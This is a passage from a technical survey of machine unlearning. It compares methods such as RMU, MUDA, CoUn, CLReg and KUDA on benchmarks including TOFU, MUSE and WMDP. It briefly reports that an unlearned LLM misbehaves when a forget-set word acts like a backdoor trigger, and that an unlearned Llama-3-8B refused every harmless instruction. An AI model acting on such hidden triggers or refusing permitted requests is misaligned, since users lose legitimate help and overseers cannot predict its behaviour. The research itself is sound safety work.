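The term needs to appear only rarely in the retained text to be protected. With $\alpha=1{,}200$, one occurrence in 1,200 tokens halves the movement, and one in 100 reduces it to a thirteenth. But the movement shrinks equally in the forgotten text, unless the network can tell dangerous uses of the term from harmless ones by context. This may be why Li and colleagues had less success with retained text from the same field. But they compared whole collections of text, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of individual terms.

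*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* provides more direct evidence. It reports that an unlearned model can misbehave when an otherwise ordinary question contains a single word from the forget set. The word acts like the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour whenever a certain input appears.

Retained text can also be too narrow in form. Wikipedia articles contain few instructions and no conversations with an assistant. This probably helps explain how Llama-3-8B kept its MMLU score while refusing every harmless instruction, since the alignment term never compared the two models' activations on such requests. Repeating the experiment with conversations in the retain set would test this explanation, but Dang and colleagues did not do so.

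Zou and colleagues chose text closer to how the model is used. Their retain set includes instructional conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama-3-8B, they also added examples of proper refusals. Leaving these out reduced the average attack success rate from 2.5% to 0.6%, but it also lowered the model's general ability. The retain set may therefore need examples even of behaviour, such as refusal, that serves the same purpose as the forgetting term.

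Repeated deletion requests also shrink the retain set. Zare Zade and colleagues simulated this on TOFU by removing up to 90% of the fictitious authors in nine rounds, and good overall performance became harder to maintain as the retained data shrank. They protected retained data with a loss on the model's outputs, so the result is only indirect evidence about activation alignment. However, an alignment term would also have fewer examples to work with after each round.

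More selective forgetting might reduce the dependence on retained text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing all features alike, even where hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap, and proposes disturbing only selected ones. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reached lower WMDP accuracy than RMU on two models, with slightly higher accuracy on MMLU topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. It used Wikitext as the retain set, so at least some of the damage to neighbouring subjects comes from how RMU forgets rather than from the choice of text.

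## Separating forgotten features from retained ones, or merging them

RMU pushes the representations of forgotten text towards a random direction, regardless of where the representations of retained text lie. Other methods set the destination relative to the retained representations, in one of two incompatible ways. Some move forgotten features in among the retained ones, because a retrained network would place them there. Others move forgotten features away from the retained ones, so that further changes to the forgotten features do less damage.

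Merging forgotten features with retained ones is based on the assumption that an unlearned model should resemble the retrained model internally as well as in its outputs. Separating them sacrifices the internal resemblance for a potentially cleaner result in the outputs.

### Where a retrained network places unseen data

The argument for merging starts from an experiment by Seo and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 on nine classes of CIFAR-10 and then on all ten. Before the second round, the network scattered images of the tenth class among the other nine, mostly near the classes they resembled. The second round gathered them into a cluster of their own. On this view, unlearning reverses the second round, so it should scatter the cluster again.

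In *CoUn*, Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) retrained a ResNet-18 without CIFAR-10's truck images, and it classified 69.3% of them as automobiles, 13.5% as airplanes and 12.6% as ships. When they instead removed a random 10% of the training images, the retrained network still classified 97.4% of the forgotten truck images as trucks. Merging therefore moves forgotten images into other classes when the forget set is a whole class, but leaves most of them in their own class when it is a random sample.

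### Dimensional alignment

Seo and colleagues measure merging with a score they call dimensional alignment. Let the columns of $H_F$ be the representations of the forget set and the columns of $H_R$ those of the retain set. The main directions of the retained features are the eigenvectors of $H_RH_R^\top$ with the largest eigenvalues. If $P$ is the projection onto the top $k$ of these directions, the score is

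$$\mathrm{DA}=\frac{\|H_FH_F^\top P\|}{\|H_FH_F^\top\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The effective rank of the retained features, an estimate of how many directions they really use, determines $k$.

Suppose the retained features all lie along the first axis and the forget set has one vector, $(3,4)$. Then $H_FH_F^\top$ has rows $(9,12)$ and $(12,16)$ and size 25. The projection sets the second column to zero, which leaves a matrix of size 15, so the score is $15/25=0.6$. For a single forgotten vector, the score is the cosine of its angle to the retained directions, so $(3,0)$ would score 1 and $(0,4)$ would score 0.

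The score compares directions, not positions along them. A forgotten vector at $(300,0)$ would also score 1, even if every retained vector had a first coordinate between −2 and 2. A high score is therefore necessary for merging but does not prove it.

On CIFAR-10, averaged over five choices of removed class, dimensional alignment was 0.34 for the original network and 0.79 for the retrained one. It also rose on two datasets with more classes, from 0.50 to 0.74 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.59 to 0.73 on Tiny-ImageNet.

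MUDA, the unlearning method Seo and colleagues built on this score, trains the network to raise the score by minimizing $-\mathrm{DA}$. The gradient of this loss passes only through the forgotten features, so it does not directly push the retained features towards the forgotten ones. The same weights produce both sets of features, however, so an update can still disturb the retained ones.

A second loss decides which classes the forgotten images join. It takes the network's predicted probabilities for a forgotten image, sets the removed class to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If the network gives an image 80% for truck, 15% for automobile and 5% for ship, the target is 75% automobile and 25% ship. With $p$ for the removed class's probability, the KL divergence of the prediction from this target is

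$$-\log(1-p),$$

so the loss penalises belief in the removed class and keeps the others in proportion. The published formula has the divergence in the opposite order, which would be infinite for any $p$ above zero, so the training code presumably uses the order given here.

MUDA alternates between an epoch of training on these two losses and an epoch of ordinary supervised training on retained images. It has no alignment term in the sense of earlier sections, because it never compares retained features with the original network's.

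Seo and colleagues tested the features with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on frozen representations. The table gives dimensional alignment and the probes' accuracy in per cent. NegGrad here means reversing the gradient on the forget set alone.

| Dataset | Network | Alignment | Probe, removed class | Probe, retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 0.34 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
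| | Retrained | 0.79 | 65.4 | 92.1 |
| | MUDA | 0.79 | 66.4 | 92.3 |
| | NegGrad | 0.55 | 66.8 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 0.50 | 75.0 | 72.1 |
| | Retrained | 0.74 | 50.8 | 71.2 |
| | MUDA | 0.73 | 37.0 | 71.1 |
| | NegGrad | 0.55 | 52.0 | 71.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Original | 0.59 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| | Retrained | 0.73 | 24.0 | 58.0 |
| | MUDA | 0.70 | 26.0 | 57.4 |
| | NegGrad | 0.74 | 29.6 | 55.1 |

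MUDA's close match on alignment is weak evidence because MUDA trains on the alignment score. The probes are a more independent test, and so is clustering. Seo and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 features into ten groups and measured how well any one group captured the removed class. The clustering score was 0.99 for the original network and 0.54 for both the retrained network and MUDA.

On CIFAR-100, the probe recognised the removed class 14 points less often after MUDA than after retraining, while NegGrad came within about a point of retraining. This result contradicts the paper's statement that MUDA was closest to retraining on every dataset and measure.

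Merging also suits removing backdoors, since images stamped with an attacker's trigger belong among the ordinary images of their true classes. After MUDA, the trigger worked 8.3% of the time, down from 99.5% in the original network and close to the retrained network's 7.4%.

Seo and colleagues leave out forget sets of randomly chosen images because a model learns almost nothing from them that it doesn't also learn from the retained images, so there is little to remove. That is true of typical images but not of memorised ones, whose owners are also the most likely to have reason to complain.

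### Moving forgotten samples towards other classes

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Unlearning*, do address random samples. They note that a network usually places training images deep inside the region of their class and test images nearer the boundary, a difference that membership inference attacks exploit. A forgotten image should therefore move outwards until it lies where a test image would.

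A contrastive unlearning loss compares each forgotten image with a batch of retained ones. It makes the forgotten image's features less similar to those of retained images in the same class and more similar to those in other classes, the reverse of ordinary supervised contrastive learning. Because each comparison involves two images, the gradient also moves the retained features, pushing those of the same class away from the forgotten image and pulling the others towards it. A supervised loss on the retained batch corrects these shifts.

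The loss alone would push a forgotten image past where test images lie and into another class. Lee and colleagues therefore stop training once accuracy on the forgotten samples drops below accuracy on test data. When they remove a whole class, no retained image shares its label, so only the pull towards other classes remains. In that case, they stop once accuracy on the removed class falls below random guessing.

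The method removed one class from a ResNet-18 trained on Mini-ImageNet in about a seventieth of the time retraining took. Accuracy on the remaining classes was 60.7%, compared with 65.6% after retraining and 51.3% for the best competing method. With the much deeper ResNet-101, the accuracy gap with retraining grew to 13 points.

Lee and colleagues removed 500 random CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18. The unlearned network's accuracy was 81.9% on test data and 81.7% on the forgotten images, compared with 84.7% and 85.3% for a network retrained without those images. A membership attack labelled 60.9% of the forgotten images as training data, close to the 63.3% for the retrained network. On a ResNet-34, it labelled 53.5% of them as training data, ten points below retraining, so the forgotten images looked less like training data than they would have if the network had never trained on them.

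Khalil and colleagues object that the method forces forgotten images out of their own class, although a retrained network would still classify most of them correctly. But their own comparison shows little harm. With 10% of CIFAR-10 removed, the network misclassified 5.5% of the forgotten images after Contrastive Unlearning and 4.8% after retraining. The stopping rule probably explains why the gap is small. The objection is stronger for class removal, where the loss pulls trucks towards whichever other classes are in the batch, including birds, rather than specifically towards automobiles.

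### Contrastive learning on retained images alone

Khalil and colleagues' CoUn method never uses the forget set. It trains the original network further on retained images with a supervised loss plus $\lambda$ times an InfoNCE loss. The InfoNCE loss makes the features of two randomly cropped or mirrored views of one image similar and pushes them away from the features of other images in the batch.

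The rest of the batch normally includes other images of the same class, so the contrastive loss loosens the classes and makes similar classes overlap. The supervised loss keeps retained images in their classes but not forgotten ones, which can drift towards whatever they resemble. Consistent with this explanation, stronger image distortions produced tighter clusters of forgotten images and worse unlearning.

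Khalil and colleagues also show that an upper bound on CoUn's error rate is higher for forgotten data than for retained data. They present this as proof that CoUn makes more errors on forgotten data, but a higher upper bound does not imply a higher error rate, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

The table gives results, in per cent, on CIFAR-100 after removing a random 10% of the training images. The last column is accuracy on the forgotten images minus test accuracy, which should be near zero if a network treats forgotten images as unseen.

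| Architecture | Network | Forgotten | Test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Retrained | 75.7 | 75.6 | 0.2 |
| | Fine-tuned on retained images | 83.6 | 76.8 | 6.9 |
| | CoUn | 78.0 | 72.9 | 5.1 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 61.3 | 61.9 | −0.6 |
| | Fine-tuned on retained images | 89.2 | 61.1 | 28.1 |
| | CoUn | 63.2 | 56.5 | 6.7 |

For the ResNet, CoUn brings forgotten accuracy close to the retrained network's mainly by lowering accuracy on all images the network has not recently trained on, and the difference column hardly improves. For the vision transformer the improvement is real, though CoUn loses more than five points of test accuracy. Khalil and colleagues' summary score averages the gaps to retraining on four measures, so a gain on forgotten data can offset a loss on test data.

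Removing a whole class was easy. Plain fine-tuning on the retained images, with no forgetting loss, made the network classify 70.3% of trucks as automobiles, against 69.3% after retraining and 69.6% after CoUn. A method that fine-tunes on retained data while reversing the gradient on the trucks made it classify only 43.6% of them as automobiles. Merging therefore happens largely by itself if the developer can train enough on retained data. Khalil and colleagues used the whole retain set and about a fifth of the computation of retraining. With only as many retained images as forgotten ones, the situation MUDA is meant for, fine-tuning raised dimensional alignment on CIFAR-10 to just 0.60 in tests by Seo and colleagues.

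### Why separation might protect retained knowledge

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, argue for the opposite aim, separating forgotten features from retained ones. They start from earlier findings that unlearning gets harder as the two sets of features overlap more, since an update meant for one set then also changes the other. If the two sets used different directions, a forgetting loss could remove the forgotten features and spare the retained ones.

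In the small network from the first section, the forgotten input lay midway between two retained inputs, so no linear map could move it while keeping both of them fixed. If the forgotten input also had a component along a third direction that no retained input used, a linear map could change that component without moving any retained input. Dimensional alignment would be low in such a network, so a low score is desirable when the goal is to separate forgotten features from retained ones and undesirable when the goal is to merge them.

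CLReg, their method, adds a contrastive term to an existing unlearning loss. An anchor $a$ is the representation of a forgotten text, averaged over its tokens and scaled to length 1. Its positive $p$ is the representation of a paraphrase of the same question. Dropout makes the two differ further. On MUSE, which has no paraphrases, dropout alone creates the difference. The negatives $n$ are 32 retained texts. For one anchor and one negative, the loss is

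$$\ell=-2\tau\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\tau}\right),\qquad m=a^\top p-a^\top n,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ the temperature. The gradient with respect to the anchor is

$$\nabla_a\ell=-2\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac{m}{\tau}\right)(p-n).$$

A descent step therefore moves the anchor towards its paraphrase and away from the retained text. With $\tau=0.5$, the weight $2\sigma(-m/\tau)$ on this step is 1 when the anchor is equally similar to both ($m=0$), 0.54 when $m=0.5$ and 0.24 when $m=1$. It shrinks as $m$ grows but never reaches zero.

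A step of size $\eta$ changes the dot product of the anchor and the retained text by $2\eta\,\sigma(-m/\tau)(p^\top n-1)$, where $p$ and $n$ are the representations of the paraphrase and the retained text. This change is negative unless $p$ and $n$ are identical. With many negatives, a decrease is no longer guaranteed, and the anchor's similarity to their weighted average $\bar n$ falls only if $p^\top\bar n<\|\bar n\|^2$. Tang and Khanna found that this condition held for 94% of updates during training.

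The derivation treats the vectors as free to move independently and holds the retained ones fixed. In training, the loss also has a gradient of $2\sigma(-m/\tau)\,a$ with respect to $n$, so unless the code blocks this gradient, each step also pushes retained texts away from the forgotten ones.

### Results on TOFU and MUSE

Tang and Khanna added CLReg to five unlearning methods that work on a model's outputs. CLReg worked best with SimNPO, which trains the model to give a low probability to the answers it should forget. They tested it on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, and on MUSE's books and news with Llama-2-7B.

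Their overall score is the harmonic mean of a forget score and a measure of retained knowledge. The forget score tracks how far each of several metrics has moved from the original model's value toward the retrained model's, with a cap at 1, so a model that goes well beyond the retrained one is not penalized. They separately report PrivLeak, which also measures overshooting. It should be near zero; negative values mean too little forgetting, and positive values mean too much.

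| Benchmark | Overall score | Forget score | Retained knowledge | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 8B | 0.774 → 0.813 | 0.911 → 0.972 | 0.673 → 0.698 | −48.7 → +55.0 |
| TOFU, 3B | 0.713 → 0.787 | 0.858 → 0.962 | 0.610 → 0.665 | −62.0 → −3.7 |
| MUSE-Books | 0.740 → 0.749 | 0.942 → 1.000 | 0.609 → 0.599 | −30.7 → −21.1 |
| MUSE-News | 0.461 → 0.572 | 0.446 → 0.877 | 0.478 → 0.424 | −90.6 → +88.7 |

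The arrows run from SimNPO alone to SimNPO with CLReg. Adding CLReg improved the overall score on all four benchmarks, both for SimNPO and for the other four methods. On TOFU, both halves of the score rose, as the argument for separation predicts. On MUSE, the model forgot more but also lost some retained knowledge, a result that any stronger forgetting loss might have produced.

Tang and Khanna chose the best of 20 settings of CLReg for each method and benchmark, so part of the gain could be luck, though probably not most of it. In a separate comparison on TOFU, 14 of 16 variants of the loss beat the same method without CLReg, and the gain with the 3B model was 0.100 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Even a single negative per anchor gave nearly the full benefit.

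CLReg also reduced overlap. Tang and Khanna measure entanglement as

$$E=\frac{\text{variance within the retain set}+\text{variance within the forget set}}{\|\mu_R-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_F-\mu\|^2},$$

where $\mu_R$, $\mu_F$ and $\mu$ are the average features of the retain set, the forget set and both together. With SimNPO, $E$ fell from 20.2 to 5.9 on TOFU with the 8B model and from 92.2 to 11.1 on MUSE-News. It can fall because the two averages move apart or because each set becomes tighter, and CLReg encourages both by pulling paraphrases together.

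### What holds the retained features in place

CLReg has no term that ties retained features to the original model's, but two things limit how far they move. The ordinary language-modelling loss on retained text penalises changes that affect predictions. CLReg also works best at the model's last layer, where changed features affect predictions most directly. When Tang and Khanna also applied it to earlier layers, the models lost more general ability.

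The CLReg paper uses two-dimensional UMAP maps of the feature space as evidence that retained features move little. The retained texts occupy about the same range with and without CLReg, while the forgotten ones spread over a region several times as wide. But UMAP mainly preserves which points are neighbours, so the maps would look much the same if every retained vector had rotated together. Like a high CKA score, they do not establish that each vector stayed near its original position.

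Benchmark scores support the milder conclusion that the features remained usable. On 13 tests of general ability, from mathematics to following instructions, SimNPO with CLReg differed from SimNPO alone by no more than the tests' statistical error. However, when the contrastive term was combined with another method on MUSE-News, doubling the term's weight from 1 to 2 reduced retained knowledge from 0.41 to 0.33.

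### Separation first, forgetting second

CLReg normally runs alongside a forgetting loss, so its benefit could come from extra training pressure on the forget set rather than from separation. To test this, Tang and Khanna trained the 3B model on TOFU for five epochs with only CLReg and the retained-text loss, then for ten with an unmodified unlearning method. The control used the unmodified method for all 15 epochs.

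| Method | 10 epochs | 15 epochs | Separation for 5, then 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
| NPO | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.704 |

This is the best evidence that separation makes later forgetting easier, although the separation stage had already caused some forgetting, which weakens the evidence. That stage cut extraction strength, a measure of how readily the model completes a forgotten text from its opening, from 0.89 to 0.43. A loss that moves the features of forgotten texts away from those the head was trained on also causes forgetting, whatever its purpose.

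Forgotten knowledge was also somewhat harder to relearn when CLReg had separated its features from retained ones. Tang and Khanna fine-tuned unlearned models on 40 of the 400 forgotten questions for 64 steps and measured the average share of the lost ability that returned over those steps. CLReg reduced this share from 0.33 to 0.23 with SimNPO, and from 0.38 to 0.13 with GradDiff, which raises the loss on forgotten text and lowers it on retained text. Models unlearned with NPO relearned very little with or without CLReg. By the last step, recovery with and without CLReg had converged, so CLReg delayed relearning but did not prevent it.

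When Tang and Khanna sent four deletion requests in a row on MUSE-News, SimNPO's retained knowledge fell by 37.1% between the first request and the fourth, from 0.475 to 0.298. With CLReg it started lower, at 0.423, but fell by only 3.0%, to 0.410. Some of that knowledge survived because the model forgot less: CLReg's forgetting score fell from 0.84 to 0.60, while SimNPO's rose from 0.56 to 1.00. The overall scores therefore ended close together, at 0.489 for CLReg and 0.460 for SimNPO.

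### The privacy failure on MUSE-News

PrivLeak is the percentage by which a membership inference attack's AUC on the unlearned model differs from its AUC on the retrained model. The attack gives a text a higher score the less likely it seems to have been in the model's training data. Its AUC is the probability that a forgotten text scores higher than a text the model never trained on. MUSE-News splits its articles at random, so the retrained model's AUC should be near 0.5, the level of chance.

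GradDiff alone had a PrivLeak of −87.8 on MUSE-News, and CLReg changed it to +99.7. The AUC thus went from near 0 to near 1. The forgotten articles had been recognisable because they looked too familiar, and they became recognisable because they looked far too strange. An attacker has only to reverse the rule. Tang and Khanna attribute the failure to the weight $\lambda$ of the contrastive term and repeated the run with other values:

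| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget score | 0.552 | 0.553 | 0.693 | 0.758 | 0.898 | 0.916 |
| Retained knowledge | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.466 | 0.455 | 0.410 | 0.326 |
| PrivLeak | −87.6 | −78.4 | +25.8 | +89.0 | +99.7 | +91.5 |

The leak passes through zero at some $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3, so a careful developer could avoid it here. But the safe range is narrow, and at such low weights the model can still lose retained knowledge. In the experiment with repeated requests, the model at $\lambda=0.3$ had lost 87% of its retained knowledge by the fourth request. A higher weight protects that knowledge over many deletions but exposes which texts the developer deleted.

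Another case besides GradDiff is SimNPO with CLReg, which reached a PrivLeak of +88.7 on the same benchmark. Tang and Khanna describe this as "slight over-unlearning". Their claim that CLReg adds no privacy risk relies on the absolute value of PrivLeak, by which 88.7 is an improvement on 90.6.

### Separation in image models

Tran and Le (2025), in *WSS-CL*, apply a similar contrastive loss to image classifiers. Their method first trains the network to give every class the same probability for forgotten images. It then pulls together two views of each forgotten image and pushes them away from retained images, while a supervised loss maintains accuracy on the retained images. A mask concentrates the changes on the weights that matter most for forgetting. It multiplies each weight's gradient by $|2\sigma(g)-1|$, where $g$ is the gradient of the forgetting loss. For small gradients this factor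 is about $|g|/2$, so a weight with a gradient of 0.01 keeps only 0.5% of its update. Tran and Le want the result to match a retrained network, but their losses train for different behavior. A network retrained without trucks classifies most of them as automobiles, rather than assigning equal probability to nine or ten classes or keeping trucks in a separate region.

Encoders trained by contrastive learning without class labels raise the same problem. *MUC* (2024), which introduced Alignment Calibration, considers unlearning during the pretraining of SimCLR and MoCo, which learn from images alone, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. These encoders learn to give two views of a training image similar representations, and the similarity is usually lower for images outside the training set. *Machine Unlearning in Contrastive Learning* (2024) therefore proposes that after unlearning,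 views of a forgotten image should be about as similar as views of an image the encoder never trained on. Losses like those in WSS-CL and CLReg instead train the model to make two versions of each forgotten example more alike, which in a contrastive encoder would strengthen the signal that identifies training data.

### One author among many

Suppose a developer has to remove one of TOFU's 200 fictitious authors and keep the others. A model retrained without this author would treat a question about the author's books much like a question about any unknown writer, and would probably invent a title. Merging aims to reproduce this behavior. It works best when the retained data contain many examples similar to the forgotten one, because their features provide a clear target for the forgotten example's features.

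A more basic difficulty with separation here is that the network has to recognise an author's name to send questions about that author to a separate region. Even if the biography is gone, the model still distinguishes this author from writers it never trained on. With CLReg at its default weight, the difference showed in the answers to forgotten questions, which were often repetitive nonsense. A classifier's average estimate that a text was clean fell from 0.87 to 0.59. At $\lambda=0.3$, the text was as coherent as without CLReg.

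TOFU's forget-quality score also showed differences from retraining. The score is a p-value, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the unlearned and retrained models. CLReg raised the p-value in most cases, so separating features can bring a model's answers closer to the retrained model's. But of the ten combinations of CLReg with a method and model size, only GradDiff on the 3B model scored above 0.05, at 0.52.

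Merging is the better aim for privacy. A person who asks for deletion wants the model to treat their data like data it never saw, and a clear gap between forgotten and retained features reveals that something was deleted. Merging still requires the right neighbours, and GNNDelete's random pairs of nodes were the wrong ones. The main merging results also come from image models, so nobody knows yet how well these methods would work for forgetting an author.

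### A class that resembles another

Trucks and automobiles are the clearest case for merging. A network retrained without trucks confuses them with automobiles, and a network unlearned with CoUn does so at nearly the same rate, with test accuracy on the other classes unchanged at about 95%. Separation would preserve much of what the developer wanted to remove. The original network had already learned to separate trucks from automobiles, and a linear probe on such features recognises the removed class almost perfectly. Moving the truck features further away may change the prediction, but the trucks remain just as easy to identify as a group.

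The considerations are different when the removed class is dangerous and its neighbour is useful, as with the microbiology of anthrax and of yeast. A model that merged the two would apply everything it knows about related organisms to a question about anthrax. A model trained without the dangerous texts would do the same, but this may help an attacker. Separation also prevents the model from using the neighbouring knowledge to answer the question. Letting users see that a developer removed weapons knowledge harms nobody's privacy, and the result doesn't have to imitate a retrained model.

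Separation is therefore the more natural aim for hazardous knowledge, provided that it spares neighbouring subjects. Tang and Khanna tested CLReg on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with Zephyr-7B. SimNPO with CLReg reduced accuracy from 44.0% to 26.0%, close to guessing, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.1% to 52.2%. SimNPO alone lowered MMLU accuracy to 52.6%, so most of the damage comes from the base method, and CLReg did not repair it. Pushing dangerous text away from retained text preserved less general ability in this test than RMU, which combines a random target with an explicit alignment term. RMU's published model scores 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions and 57.1% on MMLU.

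## How forgetting strength trades against preserved accuracy

Stronger forgetting usually lowers accuracy on retained data. For example, when Tang and Khanna raised the weight of CLReg's contrastive term on MUSE-News, the model forgot more and lost more retained knowledge. A short calculation shows how fast this loss grows and why two methods that produce the same amount of forgetting can damage a model to very different degrees.

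### A calculation for small changes

Suppose unlearning changes the network's weights by a small vector $d$. Let $f$ be the direction of steepest forgetting, which is the gradient of the forgetting term with its sign reversed. The change then lowers the forgetting term by about $f^\top d$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the retained features, the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. The retained features move by about $Jd$, so their squared displacement is $d^\top Hd$ with $H=J^\top J$. With $\alpha$ as the alignment weight, training minimizes

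$$-f^\top d+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,d^\top Hd .$$

The derivative is zero when $\alpha Hd=f$, which gives

$$d=\frac{1}{\alpha}H^{-1}f .$$

Let $F=f^\top d$ be the amount of forgetting, $D=d^\top Hd$ the squared displacement of the retained features, and $k=f^\top H^{-1}f$. Substituting the solution gives

$$F=\frac{k}{\alpha},\qquad D=\frac{k}{\alpha^2},\qquad D=\frac{F^2}{k}.$$

Doubling $\alpha$ therefore halves the forgetting and quarters the squared displacement. Changing $\alpha$ only moves the result along the curve $D=F^2/k$. More forgetting for the same displacement requires a larger $k$, which depends on the network and the two datasets.

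Suppose a network has two weights, A and B, that affect forgetting equally, so $f=(1,1)$. Let $H$ be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, so a change in A produces 100 times the squared displacement of an equal change in B. Then $H^{-1}f=(1,100)$ and $k=101$. With $\alpha=1{,}000$, the best change is 0.001 in A and 0.1 in B. About 99% of the forgetting comes from B, because retained features hardly depend on it.

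The calculation assumes steps small enough for the features to change linearly. It also assumes a forgetting term whose gradient is not zero at the start, so it does not apply to the cosine terms of KUDA and the circuit breakers until something has disturbed the forgotten features. Accuracy also does not necessarily change smoothly with displacement. With a fixed head, a small displacement may not change accuracy until inputs start to cross the boundary between classes.

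$J$ covers only the inputs in the retain set, so the calculation leaves out damage to anything else, such as the virology knowledge lost in Li and colleagues' experiments.

### Entanglement

If retained features depended on B as strongly as on A, both entries of $H$ would be 1 and $k$ would be 2 instead of 101. The same forgetting would then require about 50 times as much squared displacement, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Here, entanglement means that retained features depend on the same weights that are useful for forgetting.

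*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) tested the effect of entanglement directly by constructing forget sets with low, medium and high overlap with the retain set, measured in the original network's feature space. Every algorithm did worse when the overlap was high, though the drop was much larger for some than for others. CLReg's separation of forgotten and retained features can be understood as an attempt to raise $k$ before most of the forgetting happens.

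### Why projection can beat a larger weight

Training does not reach the best $d$ in one step. At the start no retained feature has moved, so the alignment gradient is zero and the first step follows $f$ whatever the value of $\alpha$. In the example, this step changes A and B equally and produces a squared displacement of about $F^2/4$, roughly 25 times the minimum for that amount of forgetting.

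Later steps correct the imbalance slowly. With a learning rate of $1/\alpha$, A reaches its final value in one step, while B covers only 1% of its remaining distance per step. A learning rate above $2/\alpha$ would make A overshoot by more with each step. Raising $\alpha$ doesn't help, because the learning rate has to shrink in proportion.

Projection removes the harmful part of the gradient before the step. If it deletes A's component, the update changes only B, and the squared displacement is $F^2/100$ from the first step.

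| Update in the example | Squared displacement for forgetting $F$ |
|---|---|
| Weighted loss, one step | $F^2/4$ |
| Weighted loss, ten steps | $F^2/58$ |
| Weighted loss, trained to the end | $F^2/101$ |
| Projection, any number of steps | $F^2/100$ |

Projection is far better than a weighted loss when training is short. Given enough steps, the weighted loss is very slightly better, because it also uses the small amount of forgetting that A can provide with little loss of accuracy on retained data.

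*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same imbalance for losses on a language model's outputs. The imbalance reverses later in training, when the forget gradient shrinks and the retain gradient dominates. At each step where both losses exceed a small threshold, the paper's method, JensUn++, multiplies the forgetting loss by the ratio of the retain gradient's size to the forget gradient's. Without the threshold, a retain gradient of zero at the start would make this ratio zero and stop forgetting.

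### KUDA's choice of layers

KUDA applies projection to the weights of a language model. It first selects layers by causal tracing, which estimates how much each component contributes to a correct answer. Fang and colleagues add noise to a prompt's embeddings so that the model fails, restore one component's activation to its noise-free value, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. They do this for the feed-forward part of each layer, which earlier research describes as the main store of facts.

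KUDA takes the ten layers with the largest average recovery. Starting near the middle of this list and moving deeper, it picks the first block of four consecutive layers that contains at least three of the ten. The highest tracing scores were in layers 3 to 6, but changing those layers removed little knowledge and badly damaged the model. The rule therefore depends on trial and error as well as those scores. On Zephyr-7B, the rule selects layers 6 to 9, and the best results came from blocks within layers 4 to 9.

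KUDA changes only the last feed-forward matrix in each selected layer. When Fang and colleagues also changed the attention layers' value matrices, which determine what information each token takes from earlier ones, Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy fell from 57.1% to 33.1% and the model answered more WMDP questions correctly. General language ability probably depends heavily on those matrices, so changing them shifts retained features a lot while producing little forgetting.

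### KUDA's relaxed projection

KUDA adds its cosine forgetting term to its Euclidean alignment term with no relative weight, then projects the gradient of the sum before each update.

To construct the projection, Fang and colleagues run retained text through the original model and collect the row vectors $z$ that enter each trainable matrix $W$. They then compute

$$K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^\top z_i .$$

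If an update adds $\Delta W$ to the matrix, the mean squared change in its output on this text is $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta W^\top K\,\Delta W)$. For a single matrix, $K$ therefore takes the place of $H$ in the calculation above. The singular vectors of $K$ are directions in the input space, and each singular value is the mean squared component of the retained inputs along that direction.

A strict null-space projection would allow updates only along directions whose singular value is zero. Forgotten and retained texts share so many directions that this would block most forgetting. KUDA instead allows updates along every direction with a singular value below a threshold $\tau$. The mean squared change in the matrix's output on the sampled text is then at most $\tau\|\Delta W\|^2$, where $\|\Delta W\|^2$ is the sum of the update's squared entries. This bound holds only if the final update stays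 in the allowed directions, and an optimizer such as Adam could move it out of them because it rescales each weight's gradient separately.

The threshold has a minimum useful value. In the two-weight example, $\tau=0.1$ excludes A and permits B, while $\tau=0.001$ excludes both, so the network cannot change at all. Fang and colleagues found a similar limit in practice and call it the stability boundary. They locate it by setting forgetting to full strength and lowering $\tau$ until their overall forgetting score drops below 0.9. They then choose a slightly larger $\tau$ and weaken the forgetting term step by step to recover general ability. For Zephyr-7B, the boundary was 0.001 and they chose 0.002.

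The setting that weakens forgetting is $\beta$, the constant in KUDA's forgetting term. The slope of that term with respect to the cosine $c$ has the size

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta(1-c)}} ,$$

which falls from 1 at the start to 0.95 for $\beta=0.1$, or 0.24 for $\beta=2$, once a representation is perpendicular to its original. Although KUDA has no explicit weight between its two terms, $\beta$ does much the same job later in training.

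Fang and colleagues also noticed that identical settings can give different results on different hardware. This is plausible if rounding errors, which vary between processors, trigger the forgetting.

### Results on WMDP and MUSE

The table gives accuracy in per cent on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions combined, and on MMLU.

| Model | Version | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 51.6 | 58.1 |
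| | RMU | 28.4 | 56.9 |
| | KUDA | 28.0 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 48.8 | 63.3 |
| | RMU | 27.7 | 58.3 |
| | KUDA | 26.3 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 56.5 | 73.0 |
| | RMU | 35.3 | 60.0 |
| | KUDA | 27.1 | 68.9 |

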